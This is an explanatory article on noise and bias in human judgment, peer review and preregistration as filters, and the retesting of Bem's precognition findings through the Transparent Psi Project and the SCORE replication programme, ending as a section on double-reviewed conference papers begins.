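# How peer review, transparent protocols and dissent procedures reduce noise in scientific and organisational decisions, and where they fail

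## Noise, bias and the noise floor

In peer review, specialists judge a piece of work before a journal publishes it or an agency funds it. It is one of many checks that institutions use before accepting a claim. A crime laboratory asks a second examiner to look at a fingerprint match, medical journals expect researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols, and a space agency asks its engineers before a launch whether any object. All of these checks depend on human judgment. People who judge the same case often reach different answers, and the unwanted part of that variation is called noise.

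The word "noise" comes from engineering, where it covers things like the electrical interference that makes a radio crackle. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, popularised its present sense. A "judge" here is anyone who assesses a case. Noise can arise between judges, as when two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, or within a single judge, as when a doctor reads the same scan differently on Monday and Friday. Bias is error that tends in the same direction across judgments.

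### How bias and noise add up

In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that nearly all people planning a new kitchen underestimate how long the work will take, which is a bias, and that their estimates also differ, which is noise. As an invented example of how the two combine, suppose the work takes ten weeks and four people forecast five, seven, seven and nine. Their errors are −5, −3, −3 and −1 weeks.

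The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error: square each error, then take the average. Here the squares are 25, 9, 9 and 1, and their average is 11. The average error is −3, so the bias is three weeks and its square is 9. Around that average the errors deviate by −2, 0, 0 and +2, and the mean of those squared deviations, the variance of the errors, is 2. Nine plus two makes eleven. This always works:

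mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

Each error is the bias *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaging over all the judgments removes the middle term, because the deviations average to zero. Kahneman and his co-authors use "noise" for the square root of the variance, so in their notation the average squared error is bias² + noise².

If all four forecasters settle on seven weeks, the mean squared error falls from 11 to 9, although everybody is still wrong by three weeks. Squaring gives the five-week error so much weight that removing it outweighs losing the forecast that was nearly right. If the forecasters instead keep their different forecasts and each add three weeks, the mean squared error falls to 2. Bias matters more than noise in this example, but this isn't always the case. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman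 About ‘Noise’*, that he suspected noise was the worse of the two in many situations. His suspicion is hard to check because measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, and in many professions nobody ever learns it.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise has several sources, and they call for different remedies. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, illustrate them from radiation oncology, where doctors outline a tumour on a scan to mark where the radiation should go. An oncologist who consistently draws larger outlines than a colleague contributes level noise, a difference between judges' averages. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases: two oncologists may draw equally large outlines on average and still part ways over one type of tumour. Occasion noise comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure,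 which lead one oncologist to outline the same tumour differently on different days. The book counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, and the parts add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Two reviewers score two manuscripts out of ten. Reviewer A gives them 8 and 6, and reviewer B gives both a 5. The scores for the first manuscript lie 1.5 points either side of their mean, a variance of 2.25, and those for the second lie half a point either side, a variance of 0.25. System noise squared is the average of the two variances, 1.25. Reviewer A averages 7 and reviewer B averages 5, one point either side of the overall mean of 6, so level noise squared is 1. The remaining 0.25 is pattern noise, which arises here because A prefers the first manuscript to the second and B does not. We can't tell from these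 four scores whether A's preference is stable or reflects A's mood that day. To find out, someone would have to give A the same manuscript again after A had forgotten it.

Level noise is the easiest to correct, since an editor who knows that a reviewer scores generously can subtract a point. But *Noise* reports that pattern noise is often the largest source, and it is harder to correct because it comes from judges' own values and preferences.

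### The insurance audit

Kahneman came to the subject while consulting for a large insurance company. He ran what he and his co-authors later called a noise audit, a test that measures how far judges differ when they assess the same cases separately. The judges were underwriters, who decide what premium a customer should pay. Each read the same realistic cases and put a dollar figure on them. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, 48 underwriters took part, and the audit was in 2015.

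In the account quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman also asked the company's executives how much the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, as a percentage of their average. The executives expected about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Two underwriters differ by that much if one asks $9,500 for a policy and the other asks $16,700. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 43% among claims adjusters, who decide what the company pays out. It adds that 828 senior executives from various industries also gave 10% as their median guess.

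Such errors do not cancel out financially. The insurer loses customers it overcharges, and it loses money on the claims of customers it undercharges. An investment firm that heard of these findings asked its own analysts to value a company from the same set of accounts, and Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that any two analysts differed by 44% on average. Figures from two firms do not establish how noisy a typical profession is, but they do show that managers can be wrong by a factor of five about how consistent their staff are.

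The audit did not require knowing the correct premium. All the underwriters priced the same policies, so the spread of their prices equals the spread of their errors. For the same reason, the audit cannot detect an error they all share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of review panels and hiring pipelines, points out that whatever two judges share cancels out when one compares them. An audit of the four kitchen forecasters would measure their disagreement but would not show that all of them were too optimistic.

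### The noise floor

Most measuring instruments give some reading when there is nothing to measure. Imagine a laboratory balance whose display flickers by about two milligrams either way while the pan is empty. That flicker is the noise floor of the balance, and a one-milligram grain disappears in it. If a technician averages a hundred independent readings, the flicker of the average shrinks to a tenth, because random error falls with the square root of the number of readings. Now the grain shows up. The grain weighs what it always did, and the floor has dropped beneath it. (Averaging does nothing for a balance that always reads three milligrams too heavy.)

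A method for producing claims also has a noise floor, which is the level of apparent findings it yields when there is nothing to find. If researchers test 1,000 treatments that do not work, and count a result as a finding when chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time, they will report about 50 findings. If ten of the treatments do work and the tests detect all ten, the list grows to about 60, and a reader cannot tell from it which ten are real. If only 0.5% of the ineffective treatments produced false findings, the list would hold about 15 findings, ten of them real. A very strong effect stands out under either method, but a weak one looks just like the false findings around it, so lowering the floor mainly helps readers recognise weak effects.

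Researchers can unintentionally raise the noise floor through analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the data. They may choose which patients to exclude, which outcome to report or when to stop collecting data. If a researcher can analyse an experiment in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A thousand useless treatments would then yield about 226 apparent findings instead of 50. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real increase is smaller.

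### A check as a filter

A filter is any procedure that passes some claims and stops others. It can pass an unsound claim (false acceptance) or stop a sound one (false rejection). How far to trust the claims that pass depends on the rates of both errors and on the share of incoming claims that are sound.

Let 1,000 claims arrive, of which 100 are sound. The filter passes 80% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones. That sounds respectable. But 80% of 100 is 80 and 20% of 900 is 180, so of the 260 claims that pass, only 31% are sound. Here is what happens when the arrangement changes:

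| Arrangement | Sound claims passed | Unsound claims passed | Share of passed claims that are sound | Sound claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 |
| One check, false acceptance cut to 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
| Two independent checks, both must approve | 64 | 36 | 64% | 36 |
| Two checks, the second copies the first | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 |
| One check, twice as many unsound claims | 80 | 360 | 18% | 20 |

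Two of the rows end at 64% because both multiply the odds that a claim is sound by sixteen. Before the check, those odds are 1 to 9. A check that passes 80% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, or a 31% probability. Cutting false acceptance to 5% raises the multiplier to sixteen, and so does adding a second independent check like the first (four times four). Either change gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. Adding a check loses more sound claims, though, because the second check rejects 20% of those that passed the first.

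The second check's multiplier depends on its independence, the degree to which its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A second examiner who looks at the first one's conclusion and simply signs adds no information. Partial copying is probably more common. If the second checker defers to the first in half the cases and judges afresh in the rest, 72 sound and 108 unsound claims pass, so 40% of the claims that pass are sound. An institution that counts signatures would record two checks whether the second checker judged independently, deferred in half the cases or always deferred.

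If a claim needs approval from only one of two checks, 96 sound claims pass along with 324 unsound ones, and the sound share drops to 23%. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this choice in 1986, in work that Arbuzov extends. An organisation rejects more good projects if every level must approve them, and accepts more bad ones if any unit can approve them. Which is better depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes.

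In the last row of the table, only the input changes. The checkers work exactly as well as before, but their output becomes much less reliable because more unsound claims reach them. Anything that makes unsound claims easier to produce has this effect, even if reviewers keep up with the extra volume.

### What another judge adds

Many institutions average several judgments instead of requiring every judge to approve. Let each judge's error have variance *s*², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, so that *r* = 0 means unrelated errors and *r* = 1 means identical ones. The variance of the average of *n* judgments is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

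variance of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With three reviewers, the variance falls to a third of *s*² if *r* = 0, but only to two-thirds if *r* = 0.5, which is what one and a half independent reviewers would achieve. The second term shrinks toward zero as *n* grows but the first does not change, so at *r* = 0.5 a panel of any size does no better than two independent reviewers. Arbuzov works out a more extreme case, in which twelve evaluators have such similar training that their personal leanings correlate at 0.9. The panel reduces the effect of those leanings only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their occasion noise still averages out, so the panel's verdicts look steady but remain nearly as slanted as one member's.

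In Arbuzov's simulation of three job interviewers, hires chosen by average score were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed than those chosen when each interviewer had a veto, because a veto system in effect decides on each candidate's lowest score, which may also be the unluckiest. However, the veto system needed only about 1.45 interviews per candidate instead of three, because candidates dropped out at the first refusal.

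Many of the procedures that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call "decision hygiene" help keep *r* low. They chose the name because the procedures are meant to prevent errors that nobody has diagnosed, just as hand-washing protects against germs that nobody has identified. The central procedure is to collect judgments separately before anyone discusses them. When the boss gives an estimate first, the others drift toward it, so their agreement is little evidence of the right answer. Wahid and colleagues see this risk in hospital tumour boards, where specialists discuss a patient's treatment, and suggest that members write down their recommendations beforehand.

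Other procedures change how the judgment is made. Judges can assess each component of a decision separately, on the facts, and put off forming an overall impression until the end. They can also rank cases against one another, which tends to produce less noise than scoring each on an absolute scale. Simple judgments can be made by a rule. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, a short checklist, and Kahneman told Nesterak that it almost completely removes noise among them. An algorithm gives the same output for the same input every time, so it also consistently repeats any bias in its training data.

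### Peer review, preregistration and replication

At a scientific journal, an editor first reads a submitted manuscript and may reject it at once. Otherwise, the editor sends it to a few specialists, often two or three, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. They report on its faults and merits and recommend that the journal accept it, reject it or ask for changes. The editor weighs the reports and decides. The authors often revise, and the reviewers may look again. Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment, and many never see the raw data, so they mostly judge whether the account is convincing. Authors whom one journal rejects can submit to another, and they need only one acceptance to publish. If each journal accepted 20% of unsound manuscripts, and authors tried up to three journals in turn with independent results and no revisions, 49% of unsound manuscripts would be published.

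Preregistration acts earlier, by having researchers file a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they see the data. If they name one analysis in advance but report the best of five, a reader who compares the record with the article can catch the switch. Preventing such switches would reduce the false findings in the example above from about 226 per thousand toward 50. Preregistration does not improve a poor design, and it is much less effective if nobody compares the record with the article.

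Replication tests a published claim again with new data. Like the second checks in the table, its value depends on its independence from the first. Chance errors in the first sample don't carry over to new data, but if the second team uses the same faulty instrument or leading questionnaire, the original error can recur and look like confirmation.

### Is disagreement always noise?

One of several objections to Kahneman's programme is that it is not new. Statisticians have separated bias from variance for generations. In psychology, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, trace the study of inconsistent judgment back to 1955 and complain that the book leaves it out. They cite a 1976 study in which Roose and Doherty had 16 insurance agency managers evaluate 200 job candidates on paper, then measured how well a fixed formula could reproduce each manager's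 ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so even the steadiest manager departed noticeably from any consistent rule. The correlation for the average of all 16 was 0.74. The critics are right that the idea is older than the book, but their evidence supports the book's main contention, and they recommend reading it. The idea was arguably worth repeating, since it had not reached the executives who guessed 10%.

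A more serious worry is that consistency can entrench error. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of the book, highlights two qualifications made in the book itself. The error equation assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, but often they are not: a lift manufacturer wastes money if it underestimates the maximum load, but may kill people if it overestimates it. The equation also assumes a true value, which may not exist for some judgments, such as the right punishment for a crime. *Signal failure* argues that an organisation cannot be sure that converging is safer than staying divided unless it knows what the consensus will be. In the kitchen example, agreeing on seven weeks lowers the mean squared error but removes the nine-week forecast, the only one that might have warned the household.

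The book answers the point about unequal costs by separating two steps: forecasters make the estimate as accurate as possible, and whoever decides then allows for the costs. This seems right for the lift, where a safety margin protects passengers better than disagreement among engineers does. How the forecasters converge also matters. If they write down their forecasts before anyone averages them, the nine-week forecast stays on record, but if they talk one another into seven weeks, it is lost. The point about true values is harder to answer. Where no correct sentence exists, the case for uniformity has to rest on fairness to people in similar situations, which the reviewer accepts, and not on the error equation. Peer reviewers face both kinds of question, since whether a proof is valid has an answer, but whether it is interesting enough for a particular journal may not.

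The filter example adds a reason for caution that does not depend on anyone's values. A second check that copies the first will agree with it perfectly but catch no errors that the first missed. An institution that aims for agreement among its reviewers could achieve it by training them all to make the same mistakes.

Doherty and colleagues raise a third objection, that some disagreement carries information. They use the term "judgment policy" for what the book calls stable pattern noise, the consistent way a person weighs evidence in light of goals, values, training and experience. If a statistician rejects a manuscript that a clinician admires, the statistician may have seen a fatal flaw that the clinician could not see, and averaging their scores would hide it. Mishra, reviewing the book, adds that uniform rules can ignore real differences between cases, as when an elderly patient and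 a small child receive the same drug, and that professionals who lose discretion also lose morale and creativity.

Noise means only *unwanted* variation. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody should want identical film reviewers, or a team of different experts who all say the same thing. Sibony also grants that reducing noise is sometimes not worthwhile. But somebody has to decide which differences are unwanted, and they can't tell from the size of the spread in a noise audit.

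Investigators at a United States agency that polices trucking companies were imposing different fines for identical safety violations, depending on the region and on who handled the case. In March 2005, as Doherty and colleagues recount, investigators from every region separately set fines for the same set of cases, much as in a noise audit. Analysts then worked out how much weight each person had given to criteria such as culpability and previous violations, and showed the investigators how much their fines differed and why. The investigators had not realised how much they disagreed or that they weighted the criteria differently. They argued about the weights, tested versions of a formula in the field, and after several rounds agreed on a common one, which the agency put on every federal investigator's laptop.

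## Precognition experiments: passed by reviewers, retested under an open protocol

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field, published nine experiments by Daryl Bem, an established psychologist at Cornell University. Eight gave statistically significant evidence of precognition, the ability to sense events that have not happened yet. Parapsychologists use "psi" as a general name for precognition, telepathy and similar powers. In an accompanying editorial, the editors defended their decision to accept the article and said they hoped other researchers would try to repeat the experiments.

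Bem took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. In Experiment 1, each of 100 participants looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct curtain at random only after the guess. A correct guess revealed a picture, which was erotic in some trials, and a wrong guess revealed a blank wall. Participants guessed correctly on 828 of the 1,560 erotic trials (53.1%), compared with about 780 expected by chance. Luck alone produces an excess this large about once in a hundred experiments of this size. On the other pictures, participants scored no better than chance.

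The article met the usual standards of experimental psychology, so the reviewers had no obvious reason to reject it. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the critics LeBel and Peters found the article revealing for that reason. Psychologists now had to revise either their beliefs about time and causality or their beliefs about their own methods. Reviewers judge a finished account and can't see analyses or experiments that an author leaves out.

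Critics therefore looked for signs that something had been left out. Some argued that eight successes out of nine were too many, even if precognition exists. If each experiment had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, eight or more would succeed only about 7% of the time. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) add in *Failing the Future* that the smaller experiments tended to show larger effects, which can happen when a researcher stops collecting data once the result looks good. Bem also did not mention that his software recorded participants' age, test anxiety and experience of meditation. In Experiment 9, a memory test, the person who corrected misspelled answers could see which words would favour the hypothesis.

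Bem had answers to much of this criticism. He had analysed each experiment in two to four ways and reached the same conclusion every time, and correcting the spelling had hardly changed the scores. He disclosed in his article that he had left out one exploratory experiment, which he had already presented at a conference. The critics' evidence is circumstantial and does not establish how he got his results, but it does show that an ordinary article left much open to doubt.

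### How chance turns into a finding

Because analyses of the same data overlap, it takes a simulation to work out how far analytic flexibility raises the rate of false positives. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn generated thousands of random data sets in which the groups did not truly differ, then analysed them as a flexible researcher might:

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
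|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that depends on gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and leave one out if that helps | 12.6% |
| All four of these liberties | 60.7% |

None of these choices has to feel like cheating. Suppose a psychologist tests whether a scent improves memory. The scent shows no effect on recall of words, but its effect on recall of faces is close to significant. The psychologist recruits 20 more people, which brings the result closer still, and then checks whether women and men respond differently. They appear to, the result crosses the threshold, and the psychologist stops testing. Each step has a sensible justification, but the psychologist would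 have taken different steps if the data had been different. The article reports only the last test, which appears to have a 5% risk of a false positive. With all four choices available, tests of a thousand scents that have no effect on memory would produce about 607 false positives instead of 50.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every researcher follows strict methods. Suppose a thousand teams each run one planned test of an effect that does not exist. About 50 will get a significant result by chance. If journals publish all 50 but only one in twenty of the other 950, readers will find 50 positive reports and about 48 negative ones, and may conclude that the question is open.

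The published effects will also be too large. An experiment with 1,560 trials, like Bem's, needs at least 813 hits (52.1%) to reach the usual 5% threshold for an excess of hits. If journals publish only significant results, every published experiment of that size will have a hit rate of at least 52.1%, even though the true rate is 50%.

### Parapsychology as a control group

In a drug trial, some patients take a placebo so that doctors can see how many would have recovered anyway. *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, a 2014 essay, develops Allan Crossman's suggestion that parapsychology serves as a control group for science. Parapsychologists run experiments, calculate statistics and publish in journals, much like other scientists. If psi does not exist, all their positive results come from chance, bias or error, an explanation that Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) call the "pure bias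 theory" in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*. In that case, the results show how many positive findings these methods can produce when there is no real effect, and researchers in other fields with similar practices have reason to worry.

A parapsychologist could call this argument circular, because it assumes psi does not exist in order to dismiss as noise the results offered as evidence for it. Sceptics have grounds for doubt that don't depend on the experiments. Bem and colleagues concede that no proposed mechanism for psi is compatible with current physical and biological principles, though they reply that scientists have often discovered a phenomenon long before they could explain it. Physics can make psi very improbable, but that alone will not persuade someone who thinks the experiments should change our view of physics.

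Researchers can escape this circle by treating the nonexistence of psi as a hypothesis to test. Once they remove the opportunities for bias, Bem's hits should disappear if bias produced them and remain if people can sense the future.

Even if psi does not exist, parapsychologists may not be typical researchers. A parapsychologist whose experiments all fail may have no subject left to study, a risk that biologists do not face. This is a strong motive to find effects, and it could raise the field's noise floor above that of other fields. But some of parapsychology's practices were stricter than those of mainstream psychology. In the 1970s the *European Journal of Parapsychology* tried an early version of the Registered Report, in which a journal accepts a study before the results exist. The Parapsychological Association has officially encouraged the publication of negative results since 1976.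 Bem's article also passed mainstream peer review.

The comparison therefore cannot provide a number to subtract from the findings of other fields. It shows only that, if psi does not exist, following the accepted rules was not enough to keep a nonexistent effect out of a good journal.

### Why 90 experiments did not settle it

Bem and colleagues answered their critics with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, with 12,406 participants. The average effect was tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations, but chance alone would almost never produce it across so many people. The 69 attempts by other investigators to replicate Bem's experiments had an average effect of 0.06, which chance alone would also be very unlikely to produce.

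But combining experiments does not remove an error they share, any more than averaging its readings corrects a faulty balance. The essay makes the same point about larger samples, stricter thresholds and exact replications.

The same problem affects the meta-analysis's most impressive figure, a Bayes factor of about five billion. It means the data were five billion times as likely if the effect was real as if only chance was at work, but it doesn't compare the effect with other explanations. Suppose a reader initially gives precognition one chance in a million, and gives one chance in ten to some shared flaw that would mimic it. Because the flaw predicts the same data as precognition, the results favour both equally over chance, and the flaw is still 100,000 times as likely as precognition.

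Bem and colleagues also looked for signs that authors had hidden unsuccessful studies or analyses. By their count, eight of nine tests were reassuring. The exception used the relation between a study's precision and its effect to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This reduced the average effect to 0.01, with a margin of error that included zero. Another method examines only the significant results, because real effects tend to produce many p-values far below the 5% threshold. The standard version supported a real effect, but a stricter one, designed to detect results that researchers had pushed well past the threshold, was inconclusive.

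The meta-analysis did not require preregistration. Bem and colleagues argued that an exact replication gives much the same protection, because the original experiment has already fixed the procedure and the analysis. They were partly right. The essay's objection that one of the "exact replications" dates from 2004, seven years before Bem's article, is weak, because Bem had been giving out his materials since 2000. A stronger objection is that only seven of the exact replications had passed peer review. Of those, three found clear positive effects, two found almost nothing, and two found clear negative effects. Meta-analysts also have choices to make. Bem and colleagues divided the experiments into "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" types after the fact, found an effect only in the fast ones, and suggested that conscious thought interferes with psi.

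An experiment by Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psi, and Richard Wiseman, who did not, suggests that even a fixed procedure may not stop results from depending on who runs the experiment. They tested whether people react physically when someone stares at them over a video link. They agreed on every detail, used the same laboratory and divided the sessions at random. Only Schlitz's sessions showed an effect. Nobody knows why, and it may be chance, but a meta-analysis could not detect such a difference if believers ran most of the experiments.

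Preregistered tests had already failed to reproduce the largest effect in Bem's nine experiments. Ritchie and colleagues repeated that experiment, Experiment 9, with 50 people at each of three British universities. Participants try to recall a list of words, then practise a random half of them. Bem had found that they recalled more of the words they would later practise. Ritchie and colleagues used Bem's software, and people who did not know which words had been practised corrected the spelling. Together the three experiments had a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's, and they found none. A believer could still say that sceptical experimenters had spoiled the effect, or that participants had heard about Bem's study in the news.

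### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs and colleagues wanted to design a test whose result neither side could dismiss, so they invited researchers who had taken part in the debate about Bem's work to help plan a repeat of Experiment 1. The panel had 15 members who accepted Bem's interpretation, including Bem himself, and 14 who rejected it. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the protocol was high-quality and secure against questionable research practices. The process took about nine months. The panel also approved a conclusion for each possible outcome before data collection began.

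Ten laboratories in nine countries ran the experiment between January 2020 and April 2022. Each participant made 36 guesses, 18 of them with an erotic picture as the possible reward. All the laboratories used one program on a central server. The server sent the data straight to an outside repository, which permanently recorded every change. The data became public in small batches as they came in, and a web page updated the results automatically.

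The team had fixed five points at which it would analyse the data, the first after 37,836 erotic trials. It would stop early only if four statistical tests all led to the same conclusion. One tested whether the hit rate was convincingly below 51%, and the other three compared chance with different assumptions about how large a real effect would be.

One rule dealt with participants who left early. If each person could guess twice but quit after a hit on the first guess, half the participants would leave with a perfect score. Of the rest, half would finish with one hit out of two and half with none. The average personal score would be 62.5%, even though nobody had any special ability. Counting all the guesses together would give 75 hits in 150 guesses for every 100 people, or exactly 50%. Three of the project's four tests therefore pooled all completed erotic trials, including those from abandoned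 sessions.

Each precaution addressed a particular way of explaining away the result:

| Safeguard | Explanation it removes or makes much less likely |
|---|---|
| Believers and sceptics approve the design | One side set up an unfair test |
| Preregistered analyses, with four tests that must agree | The team chose the analysis that suited it |
| Fixed points for stopping | The team stopped when the result looked good |
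| Journal accepts the study before the results exist | The study appeared only because of its result |
| Data go directly to an outside repository | Someone deleted or altered results |
| Every completed erotic trial counts | Participants or researchers dropped unlucky sessions |
| Written manuals, checklists and filmed practice sessions | Experimenters departed from the procedure |
| Central software and outside auditors | Someone tampered with the program, or nobody checked the records |

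At the first stopping point, 2,115 participants had guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, about 42 fewer hits than expected by chance. At Bem's rate, they would have scored roughly 1,200 more. All four tests favoured chance, so the team stopped. The result was 72 times as likely if people were purely guessing as if they could do better than chance.

Believers had two further explanations. Some parapsychologists think that gifted "sheep" score above chance and sceptical "goats" below it, so that the two groups cancel out. If so, people who did well on their odd-numbered trials should also have done well on their even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two was 0.03, and its margin of error included zero. The other explanation is that the experimenter's attitude affects the results. Patrizio Tressoldi, who had worked with Bem on the meta-analysis, led the laboratory in Padua,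 which tested 291 people. He scored higher than any other laboratory leader on a scale of belief in the paranormal. Across the project, the beliefs of leaders and experimenters had almost no relation to participants' hit rates.

The checks had flaws. A default setting made the server overwrite its sign-in log every few days, and the team noticed only at the end. The computing auditor thought undetected tampering was still very unlikely, because other records protected the program and the data. But the auditor worked at the University of Padua, a participating university, and had published with the leader of its laboratory. One Budapest laboratory supplied 45% of the trials. These weaknesses are minor because the experiment found no effect, and it is hard to see who would have hidden a real one from so many interested observers.

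The experiment could not rule out every form of precognition. It had more than a 95% probability of detecting a true hit rate of 51% or more, but if the true rate were 50.2%, it would wrongly favour chance guessing more than half the time. Kekecs and colleagues conclude that Bem's finding was probably an artefact, but they do not conclude that psi is impossible.

The experiment also cannot show which safeguards mattered, because every laboratory used all of them. It had 24 times as many trials as Bem's, and if he had been lucky, the larger sample alone would have been enough to correct the error. Measuring what an audit adds would require assigning laboratories at random to work with or without one, preferably on many different questions. Some of the safeguards may have prevented errors, while others mainly allowed outsiders to confirm that there were none. The second benefit is easier to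 demonstrate, because a sceptic who suspects that the team deleted data can look through the record.

### A second team and an unexpected result

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) reused the project's procedures and software in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* and added two controls. In one, a random number generator made the guesses instead of a person. A machine presumably has no precognition, so a score above or below chance would mean that the equipment or the analysis was biased. In the other, participants saw a blank background even when they guessed correctly, which removed the erotic reward. Bem had treated the chance-level scores on non-erotic pictures as his control, but neither he nor the teams who later repeated Experiment 1 had compared people's guesses with a machine's.

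The team ran three studies, with 26,483 participants in total:

| Study | Trials | Hit rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | No precognition, but a hint of fewer hits than chance |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | Significantly below chance (*p* = 0.013) |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | No difference from chance (*p* = 0.496) |

Study 1 failed to reproduce Bem's effect, but while exploring its data, the researchers noticed that people had guessed slightly worse than chance. They made this the prediction for a larger study instead of publishing it as a discovery, and Study 2 confirmed it. Many research teams would have stopped there, but Walleczek and colleagues ran an even larger study, in which the effect did not appear.

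The researchers have not identified the source of the result in Study 2, but they consider a false positive more plausible than psi. If chance is the cause, the safeguards did not fail. Preregistration stops a researcher from turning a 5% risk of error into a 60% risk, but the 5% remains, so even a perfectly run experiment will sometimes mislead. Only the third study cast doubt on the second, and it was not fully independent. The same team, including Kekecs, ran all three, so an error in the shared software could in principle have affected everything from the first project onward. The random number generator was meant to catch such errors.

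### How ordinary claims fare

Precognition is an extreme case, and most psychologists expected it to fail. The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), an initiative of the American defence research agency DARPA, has since run a much broader test of conventional claims published in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and on 1 April 2026 they released three papers in *Nature* and six preprints.

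The main replication report, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026), covers retests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Colleagues reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The retests gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%) and in the opposite direction for 24. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the success rate is 49.3%.

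Even so, 151 of the 274 claims produced a significant result in the original direction, far more than the seven or so expected by chance if all the claims had been false. But the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team had selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates. There were few negative results to select from, since about 90% of all results reported in a sample of 200 of the papers were significant.

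In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, a survey from before the results were known, experts expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and psychology and education to tie for the lowest, at 42%. The actual rates by paper were 42.5% for economics, 49.0% for psychology and 63.1% for education. With only 24 papers from economics and 13 from education, the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

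Whether a claim "replicated" also depends on the definition. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. These are five of them:

| What counts as success | Papers that succeed |
|---|---|
| The original and the replication, combined, show an effect | 74.8% |
| The two results differ by no more than sampling error in both could explain | 51% |
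| The replication is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The replication's effect lies within the original's margin of error | 39% |
| The original's effect lies within the replication's margin of error | 28.6% |

These criteria can give conflicting verdicts on the same pair of studies. Suppose the original study has 218 participants and a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 556 participants and a correlation of 0.11, all close to SCORE's median values. The replication is significant and in the same direction as the original, so it succeeds by that criterion. But its margin of error runs from about 0.03 to 0.19, which excludes 0.25, so it fails by the last criterion in the table. The second criterion also allows for the original's margin of error, which is wider. Correlations from two such samples can differ by almost 0.16 through sampling error alone, and the actual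 gap is about 0.14, so the replication succeeds by the second criterion.

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such criteria on calculated results for which they knew the true effects, using sample sizes like SCORE's. They found that one original and one replication often hold too little information for a verdict, especially when the true effect is zero or small. A replication with 556 participants will detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about two times in three. The other third of the time, a perfectly sound claim appears to fail. SCORE's high statistical power does not prevent this, because the team calculated it for effects as large as those in the original studies, and the true effects are probably smaller.

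More participants in the replication would help with that problem, but not with a small original study. If the original result is imprecise, we cannot tell whether the two studies measured the same effect, however large the replication is. The original is also likely to be an overestimate if it had to be significant to attract attention, and simply combining it with the replication carries that overestimate into the result. In the worst case that van Aert and colleagues examined, this method detected an effect 73% of the time when there was none. The 74.8% in the table comes from the same kind of combination, so it is probably too generous.

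They propose estimating the size of the effect from both studies, with a correction for how the original was selected, instead of asking whether a study replicated. They did this for the 225 SCORE pairs whose results they could express as correlations. The average correlation was 0.30 in the original studies, 0.15 in the replications and about 0.2 in the corrected estimates. Using the method that performed best in their tests, they found evidence of some effect in 73% of pairs, whereas the replication alone was significant in 59%. A fair number of the apparent failures may therefore be real effects that are smaller than first reported.

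Another of their methods weighs the evidence for no effect and for a small, medium or large one. The evidence did not clearly favour any of these four possibilities in 23% of all pairs and 37% of those in psychology, so the answer for those pairs remains unknown.

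## Conference papers and grant proposals reviewed twice

Organisers can test peer review by sending the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions. This is a noise audit of the whole procedure. Like the insurance audit, it can't show which group is right.

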